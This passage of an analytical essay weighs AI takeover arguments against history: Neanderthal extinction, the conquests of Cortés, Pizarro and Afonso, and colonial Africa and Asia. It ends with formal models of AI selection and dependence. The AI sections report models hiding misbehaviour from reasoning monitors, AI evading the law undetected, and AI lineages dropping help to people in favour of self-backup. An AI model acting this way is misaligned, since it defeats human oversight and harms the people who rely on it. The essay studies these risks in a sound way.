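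The same research weakens the idea that inbreeding caused the Neanderthals to disappear. The best-preserved genome, from a woman who lived near Goyet in Belgium about 45,000 years ago, has no sign that her parents were close relatives, unlike the genomes of two much older Neanderthals from the Altai mountains in Siberia. Harmful mutations hadn't become more common over time either. These findings are only a limited problem for Vaesen and colleagues, because inbreeding had little effect in their simulations. Their more important claim is about low birth rates in small populations, which don't leave an obvious trace in one person's genome.

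It is also risky to generalise from one woman who may have lived before the worst of the decline. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) combined 10 new sequences of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, with 49 earlier ones. They estimate that the Neanderthal population began to collapse about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago. However, an earlier radiocarbon date of 43,000 to 42,000 years ago would place the Goyet woman in the middle of this collapse.

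The study also suggests that Neanderthals had recovered from an earlier crisis, a contraction that Fotiadou and colleagues link to a severe cold period. Nearly all late Neanderthals in Europe belonged to a single maternal lineage that began to diversify about 65,000 years ago, probably in south-western France, and then spread from Spain to the Caucasus. The later collapse, from which they did not recover, came after modern humans had arrived.

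That difference suggests that modern humans were involved, but the evidence for the collapse is limited. Mitochondrial DNA traces only the maternal line, and a change in how groups mixed can look like a fall in population. Even if we could measure the collapse perfectly, we couldn't tell from that whether competition, disease or isolation caused it.

### Climate, habitat and competition

In 2020, the climate scientist Axel Timmermann simulated Neanderthals and modern humans spreading across Eurasia as the climate changed, competing for food and interbreeding. The simulated Neanderthals disappeared at a realistic time only if modern humans were considerably better at exploiting the same food. Abrupt climate change and interbreeding had much smaller effects. This is the best modelling evidence for competition, but Timmermann chose the advantage as an input. The simulation would run the same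 way whether that advantage came from sharper minds, better weapons, larger hunting parties or a broader diet.

Other studies also found that climate alone wasn't enough to explain the disappearance. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, a population model of Spain and Portugal, found that severe cold periods greatly reduced the Neanderthal population but eliminated it only if it was already fragile. A separate habitat study, described by Aix-Marseille University, found no significant loss of suitable land in the Neanderthals' last millennia and concluded that competition was a more likely cause.

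In *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026) also found that good habitat survived the cold periods, but they doubt competition was the main cause. They used the locations of archaeological sites to predict where Neanderthals and modern humans would each have done best, then mapped the connections between those areas. The best areas for the two populations overlapped by no more than 5%, according to thetimes.gr's *Mystery of Neanderthal Extinction Deepens*.

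If that figure reflects how the two populations lived, Kolodny and Feldman's assumption of very similar niches and Timmermann's explanation are both doubtful. But the figure measures how much two maps overlap, not how much the two diets did. The maps also depend on where people left remains. If modern humans had already driven Neanderthals out of the places both wanted, the surviving sites would make it look as though the two had always preferred different land.

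Perhaps more importantly, Burke and colleagues found that Neanderthal areas were less well linked than those of modern humans, especially between western and south-eastern Europe. Burke told ScienceAlert that such networks "act as a safety net", because groups in trouble can learn where the animals have gone, find partners or move temporarily onto a neighbour's land. An isolated band could die out after one bad winter, even if its members were as intelligent as anyone else in Europe.

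The causes probably also varied by region. Burke and colleagues think modern humans played a more direct part in western Europe, where they moved into some of the Neanderthals' core areas. In the south-east, poorly connected groups may have been more vulnerable to chance events and to absorption into modern human populations. This fits the DNA evidence reasonably well, since Bossoms Mesa and colleagues conclude that most interbreeding probably happened outside north-western Europe.

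Habitat maps can't show why modern humans had better connections. Their preferred land may have been less fragmented, or they may have been better at keeping up friendships over long distances. That skill would be a social or cognitive advantage of the kind that skull measurements are least likely to detect.

### How quickly a small advantage adds up

Schoenemann and colleagues doubt that a small cognitive difference could have contributed much to the Neanderthals' disappearance, partly because it came so soon after modern humans arrived. Naomichi Ogihara, who worked on the 2018 brain study, disagrees. He argues in Scientific American's *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* that even a small average difference could matter over many generations.

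Arithmetic can test part of this disagreement. Suppose modern humans start as 10% of the combined population, a generation lasts 25 years, and their numbers grow 1% faster than the Neanderthals' in each generation. After 200 generations, or 5,000 years, the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals would be 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7, times higher, and modern humans would make up about 45% of the population. With a 3% advantage, the ratio would be about 370 times higher, and they would make up about 98%.

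| Growth advantage per generation | Change in the ratio after 5,000 years | Modern human share after 5,000 years | Time to reach a 99% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2 times | 12% | 170,000 years |
| 1% | 7 times | 45% | 17,000 years |
| 2% | 52 times | 85% | 8,600 years |
| 3% | 370 times | 98% | 5,700 years |

A 3% advantage would be almost impossible to notice at the time. If 100 Neanderthal mothers raised 200 children to adulthood, 100 modern human mothers would need to raise only 206. So Ogihara is right that a few thousand years is long enough for a population with a small advantage to replace another, provided the advantage is in population growth.

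A cognitive advantage of 0.14 standard deviations would produce a growth advantage of 3% only if one standard deviation of ability raised growth by more than 20% per generation. Nobody knows the real figure for Ice Age hunters. If it were 5%, a gap of 0.14 standard deviations would raise growth by only 0.7%, and replacement would take more than 20,000 years.

Chance also matters more in small populations. Kolodny and Feldman estimate that where only hundreds or thousands of people interacted, chance could have outweighed an advantage of up to about 1%. The table applies the same advantage everywhere for thousands of years, but a real advantage might have disappeared as soon as Neanderthals copied a better tool.

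Many things besides intelligence could explain those six extra children, such as warmer clothing, earlier weaning or more relatives to help in a bad year. The Neanderthals' disappearance is therefore weak evidence that the more intelligent side wins. It better supports the idea that a population can lose its whole territory to a rival of roughly equal intelligence if that rival is more numerous, better connected or slightly faster to reproduce.

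## Conquests that succeeded and conquests that failed

Wars between human societies can test the effects of technology, experience, organisation and circumstance, but they can't show whether better brains bring dominance, because nobody has established an inborn cognitive difference between the peoples who fought them. The biologist Jared Diamond makes this point in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), which asks why the Inca emperor Atahualpa didn't capture the king of Spain. *Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) summarises Diamond's answer. Farming lets populations grow and inventions multiply, and people in the Near East could start early because protein-rich plants such as wheat and peas grew wild there. People in Mexico first had to spend thousands of years breeding maize from a wild grass with tiny seeds. The Near East's head start can account for European steel and ships without any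 difference in intelligence.

Someone who accepts the second species argument can reply that cognition produces technology and strategy, so a smarter AI would soon have plenty of both. This is reasonable, but it splits the argument into two steps, that cognition leads to technology and strategy and that those lead to dominance. The conquests are no evidence for the first step but are some of the best evidence we have on the second, though the advantages belonged to groups.

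### Three small forces

The AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that a small force with a modest lead can sometimes conquer a large part of the world. He gives three examples from the early sixteenth century:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Two years later he took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which had more than 200,000 inhabitants.
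- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured Atahualpa in an ambush and gave orders through him for months.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean in order to control its trade.

Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso did not have overwhelming technology. Their guns were slow to reload, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, so he thinks the Spaniards must have had some advantage besides their equipment. He guesses that it was "strategic and diplomatic cunning" gained from experience. The Portuguese had been attacking African ports for a century, the Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands,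 and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with anyone like them.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as recruitment. A commander wins a small battle, gains allies and uses them to win a bigger one. An army that started with 500 men and doubled after each victory would have 64,000 after seven.

By the same arithmetic, such a campaign could easily fail. If the commander has an 80% chance of winning each battle and a single defeat ends the campaign, only 21% of campaigns win all seven battles. Anyone who studied only the successful campaigns would see a series of brilliant commanders and miss the four in five who were just as able but lost.

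Kokotajlo anticipates the charge of cherry-picking. He replies that three such conquerors from one small region and period can hardly be a coincidence, and that the two largest empires in the Americas both fell. He also found Afonso only after predicting that a third case would exist. The successful prediction supports his case, but he was looking for another successful conqueror, so his search would not have found failed conquests.

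### Who took Tenochtitlan

Kokotajlo writes that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. This slightly exaggerates the gap, since he puts the Aztec force in the final battle at 80,000 to 300,000 warriors, which is 160 to 600 times the original Spanish force. The exaggeration matters much less than the number of people who fought beside the Spaniards.

Before the final siege in 1521, Cortés counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and about 700 foot soldiers, a little over 900 men. According to Kirkus Reviews, the historian Matthew Restall estimates that indigenous soldiers outnumbered Spaniards 200 to 1, and that the combined force was four or five times the size of the enemy's. That ratio implies about 180,000 indigenous soldiers, within Kokotajlo's range of 80,000 to 200,000. All these totals are rough, partly because Spanish soldiers deliberately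 understated native forces when petitioning for rewards, as *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* points out.

Cortés's most important allies were the Tlaxcaltecs, whose state had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They fought him when he first arrived and might have defeated him. As allies, they contributed tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, refuge and knowledge of the country, according to *Native conquistadors* (Carballo, 2021). In June 1520, the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed between 400 and 600 of them. Tlaxcaltec leaders took in the survivors and helped them recover, according to the American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico*. If the Tlaxcaltecs had sided with the Aztecs instead, the expedition would probably have ended then.

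Kokotajlo knows about these allies and treats them as evidence of Spanish diplomacy. Restall thinks the indigenous leaders had the larger role. According to *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), he now regrets the phrase "native allies" because it was often local leaders who recruited the Spaniards. On this view, the war was mainly a revolt against an unpopular empire. HistoryNet quotes Restall describing Cortés as "a mediocre captain" with extraordinary luck.

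Townsend gives technology more credit. On open ground the Spaniards were nearly invincible, and in several weeks of fighting after they regrouped, only one of them died. She also argues that technology kept the allies loyal. Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcaltec villages before their leaders made peace. Seven ships brought men and supplies in mid-1520, and three more came early in 1521. Many allies left when the Aztecs captured 40 Spaniards during the siege, and came back around the time another ship delivered gunpowder and crossbows. Resupply is also a good answer to Kokotajlo's thought experiment, because 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment would have had no ships bringing them more.

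Neither the Spaniards nor their indigenous allies would probably have defeated the Aztecs alone. The Tlaxcaltecs had held off the Aztecs for decades without defeating them. The Spaniards had to flee Tenochtitlan in 1520, when they had far fewer allies with them. In 1521, a reinforced Spanish army and a large indigenous one took the city together.

The evidence for Spanish cunning is weaker than Kokotajlo's account suggests. He repeats the traditional story that Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for months. Townsend finds this hard to believe, because Cortés's 500 men depended on the city for their daily food, and his letter describes Moctezuma as a prisoner in one passage and in control in the next. Cortés also had a legal motive to invent an early surrender, because the Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or lost a just war. Townsend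 thinks Cortés probably seized Moctezuma in April 1520, when a second Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez landed to arrest Cortés and he had little left to lose.

The Spaniards' advantage in information is easier to document. Moctezuma had the coast watched from 1517 and sent painters to record the newcomers' numbers, animals and boats. He also asked priests and scholars across the empire who these people were, and they found almost nothing in their records. By then, Europeans had been printing reports about the Americas for years, and Aztec treasures were on show in Brussels a year before Tenochtitlan fell.

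The allies miscalculated too. In Mexico, a victorious city normally demanded tribute and left local rulers in place, and Carballo thinks the Tlaxcaltecs expected something similar from Spain. They kept some self-government for the rest of the century, but Spain imposed much more direct control than they had expected.

### How much smallpox helped

Narváez's expedition also brought smallpox, which reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520. After readers objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease, he qualified his claim that small forces could conquer large regions, adding "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later read three long histories of the conquests, withdrew the caveat and said his original claims were correct.

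Historians disagree about how severe the smallpox epidemic in Mexico was. Francis Brooks argued that it was mild, like outbreaks in Europe at the time. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, checked the Spanish and indigenous sources and concluded that it killed between a tenth and a half of the population, perhaps near the middle of that range. Most Spanish adults had survived smallpox as children, but in Mexico the disease struck all ages at once, so there was often nobody left to bring the sick food or water. McCaa illustrates the importance of nursing with an outbreak among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99. About 6% of the infected people who accepted care died, compared with 74% in a settlement that refused it.

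The best argument for dropping the caveat is that smallpox killed people on both sides. The Aztec ruler Cuitlahuac, who had driven the Spaniards out, died of it after 80 days in power. It also killed Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcaltec leader who had persuaded his people to stay loyal to Cortés. If the disease killed 30% of the Aztecs and 30% of their indigenous enemies, the balance between them stayed the same.

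If nearly all the Spaniards were immune, a 30% fall in the local population raised their numbers relative to it by about 43%. More importantly, when local rulers died, their people asked Cortés to approve the successors, which gave him influence he hadn't won in battle. Cuitlahuac's death also came just when a new Aztec ruler needed to secure the loyalty of subject towns.

Disease probably mattered even more after the war. McCaa reports that, by most estimates, central Mexico's population fell by more than 50%, and probably by more than 75%, over the sixteenth century because of epidemics combined with forced labour and other harsh treatment. This left the survivors poorly placed to expel the Spanish. Kokotajlo may be right that Cortés could have taken Tenochtitlan without smallpox, but it is much harder to believe that Spain could have held Mexico for three centuries without it. Afonso had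 no epidemic to help him, and he never controlled much beyond his ports.

### Peru and the Indian Ocean

Pizarro arrived in the middle of an Inca civil war, after an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor. The Spaniards also had much local help, including thousands of Cañari warriors in the north. Even so, they completed their control only in 1572, forty years after capturing Atahualpa. During that time their puppet ruler, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of their reinforcements.

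Alan Covey, whose history of the conquest Dyck reviews, puts less weight on technology and disease than Diamond does. He describes Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, which suggests that they were catching up, but perhaps too late. Diamond also argues that writing helped the Spanish by spreading news of earlier conquests, news the Incas lacked. A reader commenting on Kokotajlo's talk objects that Pizarro was illiterate. But Pizarro could have heard about Cortés from other Spaniards, so belonging to a network that carried the news mattered more than his own ability to read.

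Kokotajlo is too generous in saying that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513. Afonso took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but he did not secure Hormuz until 1515. He was also wounded in a disastrous attack on Calicut, and in 1513 he failed to take Aden, so rival merchants could still ship spices through the Red Sea. The large inland states kept ruling their own territory. The Portuguese also tried to force their way into trade with China, where Ming fleets defeated them in 1521 and 1522, which counts against Kokotajlo's joke that they had no other Indian Oceans to fail at conquering.

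### Failures with the same men and weapons

When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. The men who failed often had the same equipment as those who succeeded, and some had fought beside them.

Narváez, who had earlier been sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 400 people. He sent his ships ahead along the coast and never saw them again. About 300 men marched inland with some 40 horses, looking for a rich kingdom like the one Cortés had found. Apalachee archers attacked them and then withdrew into the swamps. The Spaniards eventually ate their horses and built boats with nails made from their stirrups and spurs. Nearly all of them drowned, starved or died of disease. Four survivors reached Mexico City in 1536.

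Bad command may explain Narváez's failure, but it is harder to blame for Hernando de Soto's, since de Soto had grown rich fighting under Pizarro in Peru. He landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men and over 200 horses, and used the familiar tactic of taking local chiefs hostage. Townsend lists his campaign among those in which Spaniards defeated much larger numbers, and de Soto did win battles. But he died in 1542 without conquering any territory, and about half his men were dead by the time the rest reached Mexico. A captured chief could supply food and porters for a few weeks, but he did not rule an empire that the Spaniards could take over.

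The centralized governments of the Aztec and Inca empires seem to have helped their invaders. Both empires already had capitals, tax collectors and systems of forced labour, so whoever took the centre could govern through them. Where power was spread among many small groups, defeating one gave an invader little control over the rest. The last independent Maya kingdom, for example, held out until 1697.

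The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor to capture either. In 1553 they killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia. Their leader, Lautaro, had worked as Valdivia's groom and knew how the Spaniards used their horses. The Mapuche soon had their own cavalry. After another victory in 1598, they destroyed all the Spanish towns south of the Biobío river or forced the Spaniards to abandon them, except for those on the far southern islands. In 1641 Spain accepted the river as a frontier. European diseases had killed a large share of the Mapuche too, so epidemics alone weren't enough for a Spanish victory. The Mapuche stayed independent until the Chilean army, with modern rifles and railways, conquered them in the second half of the nineteenth century.

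Lautaro's case fits Kokotajlo's emphasis on experience. If the Spaniards won partly because they understood their opponents better, they should have lost that advantage once local people understood them. Something similar happened in Virginia. Paquiquineo, a local man who had lived among the Spaniards for years and converted to Catholicism, returned with missionaries in 1570 and then led a revolt that killed all but one of the Europeans. Philip II responded by cancelling further exploration of the coast, according to The New York Review of Books.

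Some attempts failed because of other Europeans. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought at Tenochtitlan, led an army over the snowbound Andes towards Quito. Many of the indigenous people he had forced to come froze to death, and he arrived to find that Pizarro's partner had got there first. The Welsers, a German banking family, had royal permission to colonise Venezuela and governed it from 1528, but lost it in 1556. Alvarado also faced a revolt in Guatemala by his former allies, the Kaqchikel Maya. Dyck's review covers all three episodes, which are little known outside the field.

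### Disease as a barrier in Africa

In tropical Africa, disease hindered the invaders. In the early 1570s, Francisco Barreto led several hundred Portuguese soldiers up the Zambezi to seize the gold mines of the Mutapa kingdom. Fever killed many of the men, and their horses died too, probably of an infection that tsetse flies carry. The Portuguese suspected poison and massacred the local Muslim traders. Barreto died in 1573 without reaching the mines. Portuguese traders later gained some influence in the interior, but in the 1690s an African ruler, Changamire Dombo, drove them off the Zimbabwe plateau. Portugal did conquer some territory in Angola, but most of the soldiers on its side there were African.

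The historian Philip Curtin used army medical records to work out how dangerous West Africa was for Europeans. In the 1820s and 1830s, British soldiers in Sierra Leone died at a rate of about 483 per 1,000 a year, compared with about 15 per 1,000 for those in Britain. Malaria and yellow fever were the main causes. Curtin estimated that between 250 and 750 of every 1,000 Europeans who arrived in West Africa died in their first year. After Europeans there began taking quinine regularly to prevent malaria, around the middle of the century, the number fell to between 50 and 100.

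These death rates determined whether a garrison could last. Without replacements, a force of 1,000 men would shrink to about 140 in three years at 483 deaths per 1,000 a year, but only to about 790 at 75 per 1,000.

European states conquered most of Africa within a few decades of this change, but quinine was only part of the reason. Steamships, breech-loading rifles and machine guns came into use in the same period, and doctors gave up harmful treatments such as heavy bleeding. Africans could sometimes get the new weapons too. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and artillery, and defeated an Italian invasion in 1896.

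European soldiers had the same cognitive abilities in 1830 as in 1890, and by 1830 they already had firearms and ocean-going ships. A parasite and a virus had helped keep them near the coast for centuries, whereas smallpox had helped them advance into the interior of Mexico.

### Where the military lead came from, and how much it mattered

Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) explains Europe's lead in guns, warships and fortresses by competition among its rulers. He uses a model in which two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize worth P. Each must first pay a fixed cost, b, to set up an army and a tax system. They then choose how much to spend on fighting, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total military effort. One ruler pays c₁ for each unit of effort and the other pays c₂, which is at least as much. Once both spend the amount that is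 best for them, the ruler with the higher costs wins with a probability of c₁/(c₁ + c₂). That ruler will expect to gain from fighting only if

P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

In Hoffman's model, two rulers with equal costs will both fight only if the prize is worth at least four times the fixed cost. If one ruler's costs are three times the other's, the prize has to be worth sixteen times the fixed cost. A region with one dominant power will therefore see fewer of these wars, since its neighbours won't compete. Europe had several rulers with similar costs who fought constantly, and in the model, the more rulers spend, the more they learn about making better weapons. China also fought many wars, but often against nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were of little use. The model therefore explains Europe's technological lead without assuming a cognitive one.

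Hoffman's account is one version of what historians call the military revolution thesis. According to Kinkel (2019), in *Empires of the Weak*, the thesis holds that guns and new kinds of fortress forced European rulers between 1450 and 1750 to build larger armies, and larger bureaucracies to run them. Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, objects that European expeditions overseas lacked these features. Cortés and Pizarro, for example, had no large, drilled armies. Sharman thinks Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution because they found local allies and, above all, because they deferred to powerful states they couldn't beat.

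Sharman's later book, *Empires of the Weak*, adds two more causes, disease in the Americas and many land-based Asian states' lack of interest in the sea. On this account, Europeans often controlled the oceans because no major power contested them. The English East India Company provides one of the clearest examples of deference. It went to war with the Mughal empire in 1686, lost, begged the emperor's pardon and paid a large fine to regain its trading rights.

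The fall of the Dutch colony on Taiwan also supports Sharman. In 1661 the Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong (Koxinga) landed with about 25,000 soldiers. The Dutch had fewer than 2,000, but also a modern European fortress and better warships. Zheng's soldiers beat Dutch musketeers in the open field on the first day. The fortress held out for nine months, until a defector showed Zheng which outlying fortification to attack. The garrison surrendered in February 1662. European fortress design delayed the Dutch defeat, but the Dutch were far from home and the nearest large power wanted the island.

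Sharman's account fits India after 1750 less well. The East India Company conquered most of the subcontinent over the following century, and had made great gains before industrial weapons could have made much difference. It relied largely on Indian soldiers and Indian taxes, which supports Sharman's claim about allies but not his claim about deference. He responds to the longer history by arguing that the European empires were brief. His book treats late nineteenth-century imperialism as an anomaly that ended in defeat, and the Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak* says he sees the West's "victory" as largely illusory. Even if that is true on a scale of centuries, the conquered peoples spent several generations under foreign rule, and many indigenous peoples in the Americas never got their land back.

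Hoffman and Sharman disagree less than they seem to. Competition within Europe can explain why Europeans had such good ships and forts, even if the strength of Asian and African states meant that Europeans mostly won only coasts and islands with them. The historian Daniel Headrick estimated that Europeans controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. They therefore gained more than half of the land they held in 1914 after 1800, when industry had greatly increased their advantage.

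### When the poorer side won

Farmers and city-dwellers in China had far more accumulated knowledge than the herders to their north in most subjects, including printing, engineering and medicine. The herders still conquered them more than once. The Mongols probably numbered about a million when they attacked northern China in 1211, and they eventually conquered a population of perhaps 100 million. Most Mongol men grew up riding and shooting from horseback, so they were more skilled at mounted warfare, which mattered a great deal.

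The Mongols also recruited Chinese and Muslim engineers, because mounted archers couldn't take a walled city. The Song dynasty's fortress at Xiangyang held out for years, until engineers from the Middle East built stone-throwing machines that helped to end the siege in 1273. Chinese soldiers and sailors helped to finish the conquest of China in 1279, 68 years after it began. The Manchus, another northern people, also had crucial help in 1644, when a Ming general let their army through the Great Wall to fight rebels who had already taken Beijing.

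So a group can be behind in most kinds of knowledge and still win if it leads in the right one and can use other people's skills for the rest. The lead was not permanent. In the 1750s, armies of the Manchus' own Qing dynasty, with cannon and supply lines across the steppe, destroyed the Dzungars, the last great nomadic power in the region. Many Dzungars died of smallpox.

### What separated success from failure

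The table scores five structural conditions for each of eight attacks. A plus means the condition helped the attackers, a minus means it hurt them, and a zero means it made little difference or both helped and hurt them. "Numbers" excludes allies, and "retaliation" means the damage defenders could do after losing a battle.

| Attack | Numbers | Technology | Coordination and allies | Disease | Retaliation | Outcome for the defenders |
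|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico, 1519–21 | − | + | + | + | + | Subjugation |
| Pizarro and others in Peru, 1532–72 | − | + | + | + | − | Subjugation |
| Afonso's attacks on ports, 1507–15 | − | + | + | 0 | 0 | Subjugation in several ports, coexistence inland |
| Mongols in China, 1211–79 | − | 0 | + | 0 | + | Subjugation |
| Zheng in Taiwan, 1661–62 | + | − | + | 0 | 0 | Displacement of the Dutch |
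| Narváez and de Soto in Florida, 1528–43 | − | + | − | 0 | − | Coexistence |
| Spaniards in southern Chile, 1550–1641 | − | + | 0 | + | − | Coexistence |
| Barreto on the Zambezi, 1571–73 | − | + | 0 | − | 0 | Coexistence |

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is in coordination and allies, which helped the attackers in all five successes and in none of the three failures. Technology doesn't distinguish the two groups. Europeans had the better weapons in all six of their attacks but succeeded, at least partly, in only three, and Zheng won despite having worse ships and fortifications. Small numbers didn't prevent success either. Disease stopped the attack on the Zambezi, but it wasn't enough to defeat the Mapuche.

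The table omits two conditions because they vary too little. In every case, both sides wanted the same land, trade or tribute. Most of the attackers also depended on living people to work and pay taxes, which helps explain why subjugation is so common here and elimination doesn't appear. But this dependence didn't always protect the conquered. Spanish colonists in the Caribbean needed indigenous workers, yet McCaa reports that violence and disease had brought the islands' people close to extinction by 1520. The colonists responded by raiding other islands for slaves. Like whalers, each colonist gained by taking as much as possible before someone else did.

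The pluses in the allies column match the five successes exactly, which would happen only once in 56 tries if the five pluses were placed at random. That figure overstates the evidence because the scores aren't independent of the outcomes. Anyone scoring these cases already knows who won, and it is easy to find good coordination in a winning army. Allies also help a side win, but people tend to join the side they expect to win. Cortés's allies left after a defeat and returned when his prospects improved, so the column partly measures who was already ahead.

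The choice of cases limits the inference even more. Kokotajlo's three examples show that a small force with a modest lead can conquer an empire, for which one genuine example is enough, but not how often this happens. Adding five cases chosen to balance his three doesn't fix this, because the share of successes in the table then depends on how many failures the compiler chose to include.

A better estimate would start from a list of everyone who set out, whether or not they succeeded. This is partly possible for Spain, because the crown issued licences for many of its conquests and the licences survive in the archives. A list drawn from them would leave out Cortés, whose instructions allowed him to explore and take captives but not to conquer.

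## Formal models of humans and AI that depend on each other or compete

AI systems currently depend on the people they might come to dominate, as most conquerors have. Several researchers have used mathematical models to study whether this dependence could protect people from AI far more capable than they are. The models show which outcomes follow from which assumptions, but they can't predict what AI will do.

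### Does selection make AI selfish?

Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution will work against people. Natural selection can occur without genes, as long as three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin hold: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies build different models, base new ones on old ones and imitate whatever succeeds.

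Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs wouldn't last long. Similarly, an AI agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will tend to perform better, and companies that insist on the stricter rule will lose business. Selfish people still need other people to get what they want, but Hendrycks expects that AI eventually won't need them.

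Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Which traits spread therefore depends on more than the three conditions. It also depends on who, if anyone, does the selecting, and Boudry and Friederich think selfishness tends to come from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Today's AI is domesticated in the sense that people control its reproduction by deciding which systems to develop and release. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

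Competition might still push companies to breed dangerous systems by accident. In a later essay, also called *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) replies that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers insist on it. The security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. But passengers themselves die in a crash, and crashes are widely reported. An AI that breaks the law without getting caught mostly harms other people while its owner profits, so customers have much less reason to demand a more honest one.

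Another objection is that a capable AI could work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. However, imperfect selection can itself produce concealment if developers penalise only the misbehaviour they can see. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but concealed it. Such concealment is still far from a drive for dominance.

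Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become as dangerous as he fears if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. They add that evolving AI could be dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence. Malaria parasites, for example, are dangerous even though they have no intelligence at all.

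### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao model a situation between these two, in which people influence which AI systems survive but don't fully control it. The model works as follows:

1. Many copies of an AI system share the same trained model and infrastructure. Lo and Zhao call such a family of copies a lineage.
2. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either provides a service to people or spends all its resources on making more copies. Helping costs a fraction *c* of those resources.
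3. With probability *p*, a failure hits the whole lineage at once, such as a fault in the shared model or the loss of its power supply.
4. People then restore each copy that helped them with probability *s*, and each copy that didn't with probability 1 − *s*.
5. The lineage may also be able to restore some copies without people.

Helping therefore works like insurance. It slows a lineage's growth in normal cycles but saves more copies after a failure. A lineage with no helpful copies grows fastest until the first failure, which may wipe it out. Lineages with a good mix of helpful and self-directed copies outgrow the others over time, whether or not the copies understand why.

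This effect occurs only if people direct their help to the systems that helped them. If helpful AI makes people richer and they spend the money on AI of every kind, unhelpful lineages gain just as much as helpful ones, even though they gave up nothing to help.

If people offer only restoration, and *s* is above one half, the share of helpful copies that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth is

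p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)

where *a* is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the help that people give to unhelpful copies by mistake, and the third subtracts what the lineage can do for itself. A result below 0 means that no copies help, and a result above 1 means that all of them do.

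Suppose failures happen in 2% of cycles and helping costs 10% of a copy's resources, the values Lo and Zhao use for one of their examples. If people identify helpful copies 95% of the time and the lineage is a tenth as good as people at restoring itself, the best share is 0.20 − 0.054 − 0.109, or about 4%. Other combinations give these results:

| People's accuracy (s) | AI's ability to restore itself, relative to people's (a) | Share of copies that help |
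|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 95% | 15% | 0% |

In this model, an AI that can't restore itself at all benefits from helping people only if their accuracy is at least about 85.5%. Even if people never make a mistake, the AI stops benefiting once it is about 20% as good as they are at restoring it. So an AI can lose this reason to help people before it becomes fully independent of them.

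Insurance is a weak incentive here because failures are rare, and steady rewards work much better. If people also give a bonus in normal cycles to the copies they judge helpful, every copy will help once 2*s* − 1 times the bonus makes up for the growth it loses by helping. At 95% accuracy (*s* = 0.95), a bonus of just over 11% of a copy's normal growth is enough.

### How the insurance can fail

An AI lineage can use resources to back itself up instead of helping people. In the model, if backups restore more copies than helping people does for the same resources, selection drives helping to zero, and the switch from helping to backups is abrupt.

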